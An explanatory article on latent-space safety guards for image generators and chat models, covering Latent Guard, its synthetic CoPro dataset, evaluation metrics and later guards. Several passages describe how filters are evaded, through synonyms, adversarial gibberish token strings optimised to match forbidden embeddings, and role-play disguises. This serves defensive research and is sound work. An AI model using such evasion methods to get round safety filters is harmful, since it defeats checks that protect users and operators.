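# Latent-space guardrails for generative models trained on synthetic data with contrastive learning

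## What a latent-space guardrail is and what it replaces

A guardrail, or guard, is a component that checks a generative model's inputs or outputs and blocks, flags or alters harmful ones. Many guards check the user's words or the finished output. A latent-space guardrail checks the model's internal representation of the request, which is the lists of numbers the model converts the words into before it produces anything. Latent Guard, a 2024 filter for text-to-image models, combined this approach with synthetic data and contrastive learning. A language model wrote the training examples, and contrastive learning was used to train one small network layer to place harmful requests near the names of the harms they contain. Researchers have since applied parts of this method to newer image generators, chat models and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

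### From words to picture

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "a man gets murdered". A text-to-image system such as Stable Diffusion first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, which is a separately trained network, then converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) positioned so that similar meanings have nearby vectors. A second network, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a series of steps, using the embeddings to steer every step towards a picture that fits the prompt. Most current generators do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The diffusion model doesn't use the words themselves, so the prompt affects the picture only through the embeddings.

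An operator can therefore check the prompt, the embeddings, the partly denoised image or the finished image. Earlier checks can save computation, since denoising in Stable Diffusion takes seconds and a filter on finished images can reject an image only after that work is done. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "outer guardrail" for the usual combination of a prompt filter and a filter on finished images. Its own system runs checks during generation, using a small classifier on the embeddings and a detector that inspects the image partway through denoising. When the detector stops a request, it saves at least half of the denoising steps.

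Checking the embeddings also saves computation, because the generator has to compute them anyway. The embedding classifier of Wang and colleagues adds between 5.8 and 15.8 million parameters (adjustable weights), while the two stand-alone text classifiers in their comparison have 182 and 282 million. It can be this small because the encoder has already done most of the language processing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Several of the newer generators in the InGuard tests encode them with language models such as Qwen3, which have four or eight billion parameters.

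Some generators have no separate encoder of this kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into GPT-4o's architecture. A guard designed for a stand-alone text encoder has no obvious place to attach in such a model, though the model's developer could still read its internal vectors elsewhere.

### Word lists, classifiers and language-model judges

The simplest guard is a blocklist, a set of forbidden words or phrases (the Latent Guard paper calls it a blacklist). Liu and colleagues report that the image service Midjourney refuses prompts that contain certain words. A blocklist takes very little computation and is quick to change. But it matches spelling, not meaning, so an entry for "murder" blocks "a man gets murdered" but not "a man lies stabbed in an alley". If the software also matches letters inside longer words, an entry for "gun" blocks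 the harmless prompt "the race has begun".

Attackers can automate the rephrasing too. A search program tries strings of tokens until the text encoder gives one nearly the same embedding as the forbidden word. That string looks like gibberish and isn't on any list of banned words, but the generator still draws the forbidden scene.

A trained classifier replaces the list with examples. People label a large collection of texts as safe or unsafe, and a network learns to reproduce the labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this traditional approach takes thousands of hand-curated examples, and the classifier is never given the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, somebody must gather new examples and retrain the classifier. According to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), which introduces a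 benchmark for image generators, such classifiers also generalise poorly to risky content outside their training sets. Liu and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to block pictures of a new US president after an election. The operator would have to retrain a classifier to do this, but a blocklist would need only one more entry.

Classifiers can still be good at the job they were built for. OpenAI concedes that one trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform its newer models, which reason from a written policy.

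Those newer models belong to the third family of checks, in which a large language model acts as judge. The operator gives it the request, usually with the policy in plain language, and asks for a verdict. The operator can change the policy by editing a document. The drawback is that a judge can take a lot of computing power and time. OpenAI says safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a judge with seven billion parameters took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard took about one millisecond to compare a prompt with 578 concepts. The Latent Guard figure excludes text encoding, which the generator has to do anyway. For chat models, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn across different guard models, so not every separate guard is slow.

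How much the expense matters depends on the operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists safety classifiers as the check before generation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* instead lists policy checks by a language model at that stage, followed by a reasoning model that reviews every input and the final picture. A company of OpenAI's size evidently finds the expense acceptable. The case for a one-millisecond check is stronger for operators with less money, or as a first pass that selects what gets a more expensive check, which is how OpenAI itself uses small classifiers.

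### Measuring distance in a latent space

A network's latent space is the space that contains its embeddings. The compressed images inside a diffusion model lie in a different latent space. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how a guard measures nearness.

Suppose the concept "murder" has the embedding (3, 4), the prompt "a man gets murdered" has (4, 3), and "a man gets kissed" has (4, −3). Each is an arrow from the origin, five units long. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the arrows coordinate by coordinate, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

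- "murder" and "a man gets murdered": (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- "murder" and "a man gets kissed": (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so the first prompt is at distance 0.04 from "murder" and the second at distance 1. Arrows that point the same way have distance 0, and opposite arrows have distance 2. An arrow's length doesn't affect the distance, so doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) changes none of the results. A guard could block any prompt whose distance from "murder" is below some threshold, say 0.5.

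An ordinary text encoder does not group prompts by whether they are harmful. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share three of their four words, and a general-purpose embedding reflects every word. When Liu and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of their safe and unsafe prompts, the two groups were mixed together. CLIP represents the content of a sentence well enough, but its training did not require it to separate harmful sentences from harmless ones.

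Contrastive learning rearranges the space by comparing items. Each training step uses a reference item (the anchor), an item that should lie near it (the positive), and others that should lie far from it (the negatives). Here the anchor might be "murder", the positive "a man gets murdered", and one of the negatives "a man gets kissed". The training procedure measures how similar each prompt's embedding is to the anchor's, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to increase the positive's similarity relative to that of the negatives. It repeats this with other concepts and prompts until the arrangement stops changing much.

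The choice of negatives determines what the network learns. If every negative resembled "a bowl of fruit on a table", the network could succeed by placing all prompts about people near "murder". The negative "a man gets kissed" prevents this because it is also about a person and differs from the positive only in its last word. A negative this similar to the positive is called a hard negative. Few collections of real prompts contain such pairs, which is a good reason to have a language model write them.

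### Latent Guard and the detection of concepts

Liu and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Oxford, published Latent Guard in April 2024, and the European Conference on Computer Vision accepted it that year. They released the training data in July and the code and trained weights in September. Contrastive losses and pretrained text encoders were already familiar, but the team combined them in a new way for this task. A language model writes unsafe prompts and safe rewrites of them, and a contrastive loss trains a layer of 1.3 million parameters on top of the generator's own text encoder, which stays unchanged.

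Latent Guard compares a prompt with a list of concepts, each a word or short phrase such as "murder", and blocks the prompt if it is close enough to any one of them. A classifier instead labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe. Latent Guard works like a blocklist but compares embeddings rather than spelling, so it can still match a synonym or a string of adversarial gibberish to the concept it stands for. An operator can also add a concept after training, because the system only has to compute one more embedding.

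Some evidence suggests that the choice helps accuracy as well as flexibility. When Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data as a plain safe/unsafe classifier, it misclassified about five more prompts per hundred on two outside test sets. The gap is modest and comes from a single comparison.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on which concepts the operator lists. An unlisted harm gets through unless it is close to a listed concept. Checking for a concept is also cruder than checking for harm, because a poster for a campaign against gun violence contains the concept "gun violence", as does a picture that glorifies it.

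Later systems tend to keep one part of Latent Guard's design and drop another. InGuard's embedding classifier takes its input from the generator's own encoder, but it assigns risk levels to the whole prompt and uses no contrastive loss. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a guard for chat models that uses a language model's internal layers and has 250 times fewer trainable parameters than open guard models. Latent Guard is still used as a point of comparison. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters treat dialects, tests it alongside a trained classifier and OpenAI's Moderation API.

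### How researchers score a guard

Imagine a test with 100 prompts, 20 unsafe and 80 safe, and a guard that makes these decisions:

| | Flagged | Allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts | 16 | 4 |
| Safe prompts | 8 | 72 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here 16 + 72 out of 100, or 88%. It can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. For example, a guard that allowed everything would score 80% on this test.

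The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that the guard wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe prompts that it misses, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Its complement is recall, the share of unsafe prompts that the guard catches, here 80%. Recall does not measure how many harmless requests the guard turns away. OpenAI, for example, generated 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke violations, and its grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The check on prompts caught 529 of those 685, a recall of 77.2%. Adding the check on images raised the total to 658, or 96.1%.

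F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that stays low if either is low. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, which in the table is 16 out of 24, or 67%. The table's F1 is 0.73. The guard that allowed everything would have an F1 of zero.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, the distance or score at which the decision changes from allow to block. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a guard scores a random unsafe input as riskier than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six possible unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A guard with a high AUC ranks prompts well, but an operator can still lose much of the benefit by setting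 the threshold badly.

Calibration error is the average gap between a guard's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a guard makes ten decisions at 90% confidence and gets seven right, a gap of 20 points, then makes ten more at 60% confidence and gets six right, with no gap. Its calibration error is 10 points. Calibration matters when the operator accepts confident verdicts and sends doubtful ones to a slower check or a person. An overconfident guard then lets harmful requests through without review, while an underconfident one sends correct decisions to review unnecessarily. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that every public guard tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one kind of input outside the guard's training, such as the record of an agent's actions.

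## Listing harmful concepts and writing paired prompts with a language model

A guard like Latent Guard learns from sets of three texts: a concept, a prompt that contains it, and a similar prompt that does not. Liu and colleagues knew of no public dataset that linked unsafe prompts to concepts in this way, so they had a language model write one, CoPro (Concepts and Prompts). Following a separate instruction for each step, the model listed the concepts, wrote unsafe captions around each concept, and rewrote each caption as a safe one. Because the model wrote the prompts, the wording of those instructions has a large effect on what a guard trained on CoPro can learn.

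### From "murder" to "a man gets kissed"

Liu and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model from the French company Mistral AI. For the first step, they gave it a category of harm and some seed terms, and told it to write 50 more varied words or short phrases. The seeds for violence include "murder", "terrorist" and "psychopath". An operator could also write the list by hand or take it from an existing blocklist without changing the later steps.

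The finished list has 723 concepts, some much more closely tied to harm than others. "Labor trafficking" and "physical abuse" are harms in themselves, while "scars", "alcoholic" and "infestation" are not. The seeds for hate are mostly slurs but also include "jew", an ordinary name for a member of a people. If that word ends up on an operator's blocklist, the guard may refuse a request for a picture of a Jewish wedding, so someone should read the list before using it.

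In the second step, the model receives one concept and writes ten captions, each describing a scene around it. Each caption must be one grammatical sentence of at most 20 words and contain the exact concept word, not a synonym. Liu and colleagues used an uncensored version of Mixtral because safety training would cause refusals. They also gave the model good and bad examples. The good ones, for "gun", include a detective running weary fingers over a trusted gun and a gun hidden in a neon-lit alley. The bad one, for "fascism", is a protestor's sign with the word crossed out, because captions should use the word to describe the scene, not show it as written text. The paper's example of an unsafe caption for "murder" is "a man gets murdered".

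In the third step, the language model writes a safe version of that caption by removing the murder but keeping the man. The result, "a man gets kissed", is a hard negative for "murder". When Liu and colleagues trained without these safe versions, the AUC on captions with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

### Held-out concepts and test sets

Liu and colleagues trained the guard on 578 of the concepts and held out the other 145 to test whether it could recognise concepts absent from its training data. Each unsafe caption has one safe rewrite, so the counts in the table are numbers of pairs.

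| | Concepts | Training pairs | Validation pairs | Test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training concepts | 578 | 32,528 | 3,000 | 8,172 |
| Held-out concepts | 145 | none | 3,000 | 9,826 |

The paper calls the held-out concepts "out-of-distribution", which overstates how much they differ from the training concepts. They come from a similar list, and the same instruction produced the captions for both groups. The held-out test therefore covers new words, but not prompts in a different style, such as those real users type.

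Liu and colleagues used two more sets only for evaluation. Both replace the concept in an unsafe caption and keep the other words. For the synonym set, a language model supplies another term of similar severity, so "physical abuse" becomes "brutalization". The replacement is mechanical and can produce odd English. In one caption, "shoot" becomes "gun downs", so a police officer "gun downs pepper balls" to disperse a crowd.

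For the adversarial set, a search program replaces the concept with a gibberish string that keeps the prompt's embedding close to the original. The program is not allowed to use the 1,000 words closest in meaning to the concept, so it can't substitute a synonym.

### How many prompts CoPro contains

The splits in the table add up to 56,526 pairs, or 113,052 prompts, but the paper gives a total of 226,104, exactly twice as many. The paper describes synonym and adversarial sets only for validation and testing, and adding those would give at most 161,048 prompts. The paper's total would match if CoPro had four versions of every caption: unsafe, safe, synonym and adversarial.

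Other published counts don't settle CoPro's total size. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, lists 56,526 prompts, which equals the number of unsafe captions alone. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, counted 46,072 prompts in CoPro's public GitHub release, which matches no combination of the splits in the table. The release may be incomplete, or the reviewers may have removed some prompts, such as duplicates. The split sizes are the safest figures to cite because the reported experiments use them. Getting an exact total would require counting the files.

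### The effect of fewer training concepts

Writing more captions is easy, but extending the concept list takes more care. To see how many concepts the training needs, Liu and colleagues retrained the guard on 300, 150 and 75 of the original 578 concepts and measured the AUC on the same test sets each time. "Plain" captions in the table contain the concept word.

| Test captions | Trained on 578 concepts | Trained on 300 | Trained on 150 | Trained on 75 |
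| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 578 concepts, plain | 0.985 | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.864 |
| Original 578 concepts, synonym | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.845 |
| Original 578 concepts, adversarial | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| Held-out concepts, plain | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.884 |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.861 | 0.870 |
| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.911 | 0.882 |

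The fall from 0.985 to 0.864 in the first row combines two effects. A guard trained on 75 concepts has less to learn from, and most of the 578 concepts in that test are new to it. The held-out concepts make a fairer comparison because they are new to every version of the guard. On plain captions about them, the AUC falls only from 0.944 to 0.884. So a guard can learn most of the general skill of matching a prompt to an unfamiliar concept from a fairly short list.

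Training the guard on more concepts usually improves it, though not with every increase. On held-out adversarial captions, the guard trained on 300 concepts did slightly better than the one trained on 578, so differences of about a point may be noise. On plain held-out captions, the AUC still rose between 300 and 578 concepts, and a longer list might raise it further.

Dropping concepts presumably drops their captions too. CoPro has about 56 training pairs per concept, so 75 concepts would supply roughly 4,200 pairs instead of 32,528. The experiment therefore can't separate the variety of concepts from the sheer amount of text. An operator with a short list would want to know whether several hundred captions per concept could make up for it, and these results don't answer that. (The length of the blocklist once the guard is running is a separate setting, with its own effect on accuracy.)

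### How harmful the unsafe captions are

A CoPro caption counts as unsafe because the model wrote it around a listed concept, which doesn't guarantee a harmful picture. One of Liu and colleagues' sample captions, for "scars", describes a young girl proudly showing the wounds she got falling off her bike. Another, in which adversarial text replaces the concept "boobs", describes a mother holding her newborn close to feed it. Such cases are likely because the caption instruction requires the concept word but not a harmful scene.

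Liu and colleagues generated images from the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran two detectors on them. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 covers a broader range of violent, sexual and graphic content. The detectors flagged 22.6% of the CoPro images, compared with 36.3% for I2P and 47.1% for Unsafe Diffusion, two older collections of unsafe prompts. The AlignGuard paper reports a rate of 6% for COCO, a set of captions for everyday photographs.

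More than three quarters of the CoPro images passed both detectors. The detectors may have missed some harmful images, since Liu and colleagues warn that they may be less accurate on generated images. Stable Diffusion may also have left out some harmful content, because it doesn't always draw what a caption describes. But both problems affect the other collections too, so many CoPro captions must be rather mild. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the language model's limited ability. The instruction is probably also partly responsible, since one of its good examples was a detective holding a gun.

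The rates for synonym captions (22.3%) and adversarial captions (22.1%) are close to the 23.2% for unsafe captions that keep the concept word, so the replacements preserved most of whatever harm the captions had. Liu and colleagues don't give a separate rate for the safe rewrites, which is needed to show how well CoPro's labels separate harmful pictures from harmless ones.

The accuracy of a plain word list also suggests that the labels are loose. If Mixtral had followed its instructions perfectly, every unsafe test caption would contain a listed word and no safe rewrite would, so a word list would be right almost every time. Liu and colleagues found that it was right for 80.5% of the plain captions about training concepts and 89.5% of those about held-out ones. Because the test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, 80.5% accuracy means that the miss rate and the false positive rate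 add up to 39 percentage points. Crude letter matching, such as finding "gun" in "begun", accounts for some of that. The rest probably comes from captions that lack the required word and rewrites that still contain a listed one. Even one of the good examples in the caption instruction lacks the required word, since it mentions gunpowder but no gun.

None of this is a serious problem for a guard meant to detect concepts, because the detective is in fact holding a gun. But a CoPro score is misleading as a measure of harm detection, because blocking the prompt about the girl with the bike counts as correct. Bavalatti and colleagues used a stricter definition in their review. They set aside the original labels of all eight datasets they covered, counted a prompt as harmful only if a person could readily see the potential for harm, and added a category for benign prompts.

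### Whether the guard could learn tone instead of harm

The paper and its supplement describe the safe rewrites differently. According to the paper, the language model removes the unsafe concept "without modifying the rest of the text". The instruction in the supplement tells the model to turn the core idea into "a very positive statement", which can be the opposite of the original. A model that followed this literally might turn "a man gets murdered" into "a man celebrates with everyone who loves him" (an invented example), which removes the murder but also replaces most of the sentence and completely changes its mood.

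The unsafe example captions that Mixtral had to imitate are gloomy, full of fear, tense hands, rain and dark alleys. If Mixtral's captions follow that style, the two prompts in each pair differ in tone as well as in harm, and a guard can learn to separate them by either one. Nothing in the training pushes the guard to use harm if tone is easier to pick up. A guard that relied on tone would tend to flag a prompt about mourners at a grave and might allow a cheerful description of an atrocity. This is an inference from the wording of the instructions, and no one has measured such a failure in Latent Guard.

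CoPro's test sets can't rule out that a guard relies on mood, because the same instruction produced their safe prompts. The synonym and adversarial sets don't help, since they change only the concept in each caption. The rest of the sentence keeps its mood, so a guard that relied on mood would still do well. Mood might also explain a result that surprised Liu and colleagues. When they plotted the embeddings after training, safe and unsafe prompts fell into separate regions, although the training objective only matches prompts with concepts. They suggest that a high-level notion of safety had emerged, but a notion of cheerfulness could produce much the same plot.

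Evidence also suggests that the guard learned more than tone. Liu and colleagues found that the concept nearest to each unsafe caption was the right one 93.1% of the time, and a gloomy tone alone isn't enough to distinguish "murder" from "fascism". The training also separates each concept from unsafe captions about other concepts, which are just as gloomy. But the guard blocks a prompt if it is close enough to any one concept, so tone could still affect the decision by moving the prompt slightly closer to all of them.

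Results on outside data also suggest that the guard learned more than tone, but they don't settle the question. The guard reached an AUC of 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on a mixture of I2P prompts and COCO captions. COCO captions are plain descriptions and not especially positive, so the guard can beat chance without very positive safe prompts. Both figures are well below the 0.985 on CoPro. The loss of a tone cue could explain some of the drop, but so could unfamiliar phrasing or harms missing from the concept list. Most plausibly, the guard learned concepts but also relied on tone to some unknown extent.

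A direct test would vary harm and tone separately, with prompts like these:

| | Grim tone | Cheerful tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | "a man gets murdered in a dark alley" | "smiling friends applaud as a man gets murdered" |
| Harmless | "a widow weeps at a grave in the rain" | "a man gets kissed at a sunny wedding" |

A guard that detects harm should treat the two prompts in each row alike. A guard that relies on tone would flag the widow prompt more often than the wedding prompt, and would miss the prompt about applauding friends more often than the one about the dark alley. With a few hundred prompts in each cell, these two differences in rates would measure how much the guard relies on tone.

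It would also help to measure how much the captions in each CoPro pair differ in tone. Bavalatti and colleagues scored the sentiment of prompts with TextBlob, a software library that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Researchers could use the same score to compare each unsafe caption with its safe rewrite, after removing the concept word, which would lower the score by itself. If the gap is large, the next step would be to write new safe captions with an instruction to change as little as possible, retrain the guard, and check whether it stops flagging the widow example.

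### What CoPro v2 changed

Liu, Chen and colleagues built a second version of the dataset for AlignGuard (earlier called SafetyDPO). AlignGuard retrains the image generator itself, rather than adding a separate check, so that a harmful prompt leads to a similar but harmless picture. This required pictures as well as text, and the team wanted captions that reliably led to harmful pictures.

| | CoPro | CoPro v2 |
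| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 723 | the same 723 |
| Language model | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
| Longest caption | 20 words | 15 words |
| Pairs | 56,526 | 23,690 (15,690 for training, 8,000 for testing) |
| Images | none | one for each prompt |
| Share of images flagged as harmful | 23% | 43% |
| Instruction for safe rewrites | "a very positive statement" | unchanged |

The main change is that the instruction for unsafe captions now requires the model to write something offensive, violent or sexually explicit every time, and to choose the offensive meaning if a concept also has an innocent one. The new examples of bad captions include a polaroid of a gun on a wall and children playing with toy guns. The detective with his trusted gun, which was a good example in the original, would be hard to justify under these rules.

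This deals with many of the mild captions but creates a different problem for training a concept detector on the data. One of the 723 concepts is "leftist", in the hate category, and its sample caption describes extreme leftists slaughtering people in the street. If most captions for a political label look like that, a guard may learn to associate the label itself with killing. The possible tone shortcut also remains, because the rewrite instruction hasn't changed. It may even be stronger, since harsher captions are now paired with rewrites as positive as before.

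AlignGuard also provides some evidence that close pairs are useful outside contrastive learning. It trains the generator to prefer the safe one of two pictures for an unsafe prompt. When the safe picture came from the paired rewrite of the prompt, 7% of the retrained generator's images for CoPro v2 test prompts were harmful. The figure was 21% when a black image replaced the safe picture, and 16% when the replacement was the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it.

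The table makes it look more certain than it is how much more harmful the new captions are. AlignGuard gives a rate of 43% for the dataset, and 51% for its test prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 before any retraining. *When Safety Collides*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, sampled 1,000 CoPro v2 prompts and used the same generator and the same two detectors, but found a rate of only 27.0%. It found 44.9% for I2P and 54.2% for Unsafe Diffusion, so CoPro v2 had the lowest rate of the three, whereas AlignGuard ranks it above I2P. The paper had the generator follow prompts more strongly than usual, but that can't easily explain a lower rate for CoPro v2 alongside a higher one for I2P. The sample may have included some of the safe rewrites, which would produce such a figure, but this is only a guess.

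Most later papers that use CoPro v2 aim to make generators safer, as AlignGuard does. *When Safety Collides* uses it as a benchmark for steering a generator away from several kinds of harm at once, and its best method reduced the share of harmful images from 27.0% to 5.0%. *SPOT* (2026), which adjusts risky prompts without retraining the generator, uses 1,000 of the unsafe prompts and their images for fitting. The dataset is public on Visualignment's Hugging Face page, in versions for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. These results all concern generated images, so they don't show whether training Latent Guard on CoPro v2 would improve it.

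For a commercial system, Liu and colleagues recommend generating new captions with their procedure rather than relying on the released data and weights, which attackers can also study. An operator who does this can also choose the language model's instructions. It would be sensible to ask for both harmful scenes, as in CoPro v2, and safe rewrites that change only the harmful words, as the original paper describes.

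## Making synthetic data closer to real use and checking its labels

Prompts that a language model writes tend to have four faults as training data. They sound alike because one model wrote them all from the same few instructions. They include few borderline cases, such as a harmless question full of alarming words. Some are mislabeled because the model didn't write what the instruction asked for. And they differ from what real users type, as CoPro's mild captions and cheerful rewrites do.

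Later projects have tried to fix each fault. They start from real prompts or pictures, write a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, have a second model check the labels, or discard text that doesn't resemble real traffic. Most of these projects train guards for chat models, but the methods could apply equally well to image captions. Only some of the experiments measure the effect of the fix separately.

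### Starting from real prompts and pictures

One way to vary the style is to show the language model real examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes Astroware AI's family of guards for chat prompts. The developers found that synthetic prompts look "too clean", meaning grammatical, explicit and uniform. For each new prompt, their pipeline retrieves a real one and has the model match its length, tone and vocabulary. The pipeline also sets a shorter target length than it needs, because the model's output tends to exceed the target. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers guards for agents, instead divides the writing among 74 open models.

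*InGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, introduces RevGen, a test set of 10,000 prompts for image generators, and uses the same pipeline to produce training data. A vision-language model receives a picture from the internet and writes a prompt meant to reproduce it, in English and in Chinese, so the objects, actions and composition come from a real scene. The pipeline then clusters the prompts by wording and takes a limited number from each cluster so that no single kind of scene dominates. It takes the prompts nearest each cluster's centre, which probably excludes some of the more unusual prompts.

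To measure variety, the team generated pictures from the prompts and computed the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of clearly different pictures in a set. For a hundred pictures, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 100 if they are entirely dissimilar. RevGen scored highest on three of the five generators, with 79.72 on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, 58.80 on Qwen-Image-2512 and 52.97 on InternVL-U. An older benchmark, T2ISafety, scored highest on the other two, Z-Image-Turbo and HunyuanImage-2.1. The team compared RevGen only with other benchmarks, not with prompts that a language model wrote without pictures, so these scores don't measure how much using pictures to write the prompts helped.

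RevGen's prompts also produce the kind of picture their labels describe fairly often. The table gives the share of sexual prompts that led to a picture judged pornographic, for RevGen and its two strongest competitors. Ring-A-Bell contains prompts that an attack program optimised against older versions of Stable Diffusion. Six-CD keeps a prompt only if it produced an unsafe picture in at least four of five attempts.

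| Generator | RevGen | Ring-A-Bell | Six-CD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.1% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.7% | 44.8% | 26.1% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 55.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 30.5% | 52.8% | 11.2% |
| InternVL-U | 47.1% | 44.8% | 17.0% |

RevGen leads on every generator except FLUX.2-klein, where Ring-A-Bell is far ahead. RevGen's two-point lead on InternVL-U means little. On four of the generators, Ring-A-Bell's percentages are exact fractions of 58 (35 out of 58 is 60.3%), so they may be based on only a few dozen pictures.

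Deriving many prompts from one picture risks leakage between the training and test sets. If the English version of a prompt is in the training set and the Chinese version is in the test set, a guard can score well by recognising the scene. RevGen therefore puts everything derived from one picture, including translations and rewrites, on the same side of the split. Astroware does the same with everything derived from one concept.

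### Harmless prompts close to the boundary

Some of RevGen's harmless prompts are deliberately similar to its risky ones. The policy it tests forbids five cartoon characters, including Doraemon, a blue robot cat. Its harmless prompts include Doraemon's friend Nobita and lookalikes such as "a round blue robot animal without ears". For sexual content, RevGen grades prompts from 0 to 5 and counts those graded 3 or higher as risky. Ordinary swimwear is graded 2, so it tests whether a guard wrongly flags harmless prompts.

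The gore scale makes less sense. Prompts count as risky from level 2, and *InGuard* defines level 3 as mild tension, such as a dark atmosphere or a dangerous object not being used to harm anyone. A fight with no described injury is level 1 and counts as safe. A guard trained on these labels could learn the shortcut of flagging gloomy scenes, which CoPro's instructions also make more likely. Prompts with only mild tension are probably a minority, since 72% to 91% of the gore prompts produced gory pictures, depending on the generator.

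One language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, assigned all of RevGen's prompt and picture labels. People checked the labels on about 1,000 pictures and found more than 98% correct. This check supports the picture labels, but it did not test the prompt labels, which the prompt classifier learns from.

Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0* builds borderline cases from a rulebook of 2,940 narrow subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the legitimate uses that most resemble it. For arson, one of these is fire investigation, which shares words such as "accelerant". A language model writes a harmful prompt and a legitimate one in one go, with the same topic and vocabulary but different purposes. In an invented example, one prompt might ask how to burn down a shop without leaving traces of accelerant, and the other how investigators find traces of accelerant in a burnt shop. The pipeline also adds disguises, such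 as role play or a block of code, to both kinds of prompt so that the presence of a disguise doesn't indicate the label.

For an earlier version of its guard, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a multilingual test, the smaller of the two released guards wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. Astroware attributes the gap to having less training data in those languages.

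On seven English benchmarks, the same guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight other open guards. The guards also differ in base model and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Familiar style may explain part of the lead, because Astroware used prompts from the training sets of ToxicChat and WildGuard as style examples. The guard beat its best rival by 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuard, but by 2.7 on OpenAI's moderation set, which isn't among the listed sources of examples.

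### Rewriting patients' questions to change one grade

A real prompt can also be one half of a pair. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) started with 79,658 searches that patients had typed in Czech on a cancer centre's website. With oncologists, they defined scales from 0 to 2 for medical and psychological urgency. "I have a cough" is a 0 for medical urgency, and a swollen face with trouble breathing is a 2. Only 28 searches had the top medical grade and only two had the top psychological grade. These were too few to train on, and the team reserved them all for evaluation.

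A language model therefore rewrote ordinary queries to a higher grade while keeping their topic, length and style. A second model, from a different company, graded each rewrite without being given the intended grade, so it could not simply repeat it. The team kept a rewrite only if the two grades matched, which happened for 94% of the medical rewrites and 90% of the psychological ones. These percentages measure agreement between two models, so a wrong label can remain in the data if both models make the same mistake about a symptom.

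The team used the pairs to find a direction in the embedding space. It subtracted the embedding of each original query from that of its rewrite and averaged the differences:

direction = (1/N) × Σ (embedding of rewrite − embedding of original)

If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which keeps the change both pairs share and cancels the rest. The method scores a new query by taking the dot product of its embedding and this average direction. It uses contrasting pairs but no contrastive loss, and it leaves the embedding model unchanged.

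The pairing matters because it cancels the topic. For a third scale, which measures how sensitive a subject is, the team had no matched pairs and mostly subtracted a general average instead. Topic explained 81% of the variation in scores on that scale, compared with 12% on the medical urgency scale and 22% on the psychological urgency scale. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since sensitivity depends on topic by definition.

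Two oncologists graded 90 real queries, and the team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement between the method and the oncologists was 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 between the two oncologists. The method's scores are somewhat inflated because the team used the same 90 queries to choose the best of 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction. The method caught all 28 real queries that a language model had graded as emergencies, but it also escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless ones.

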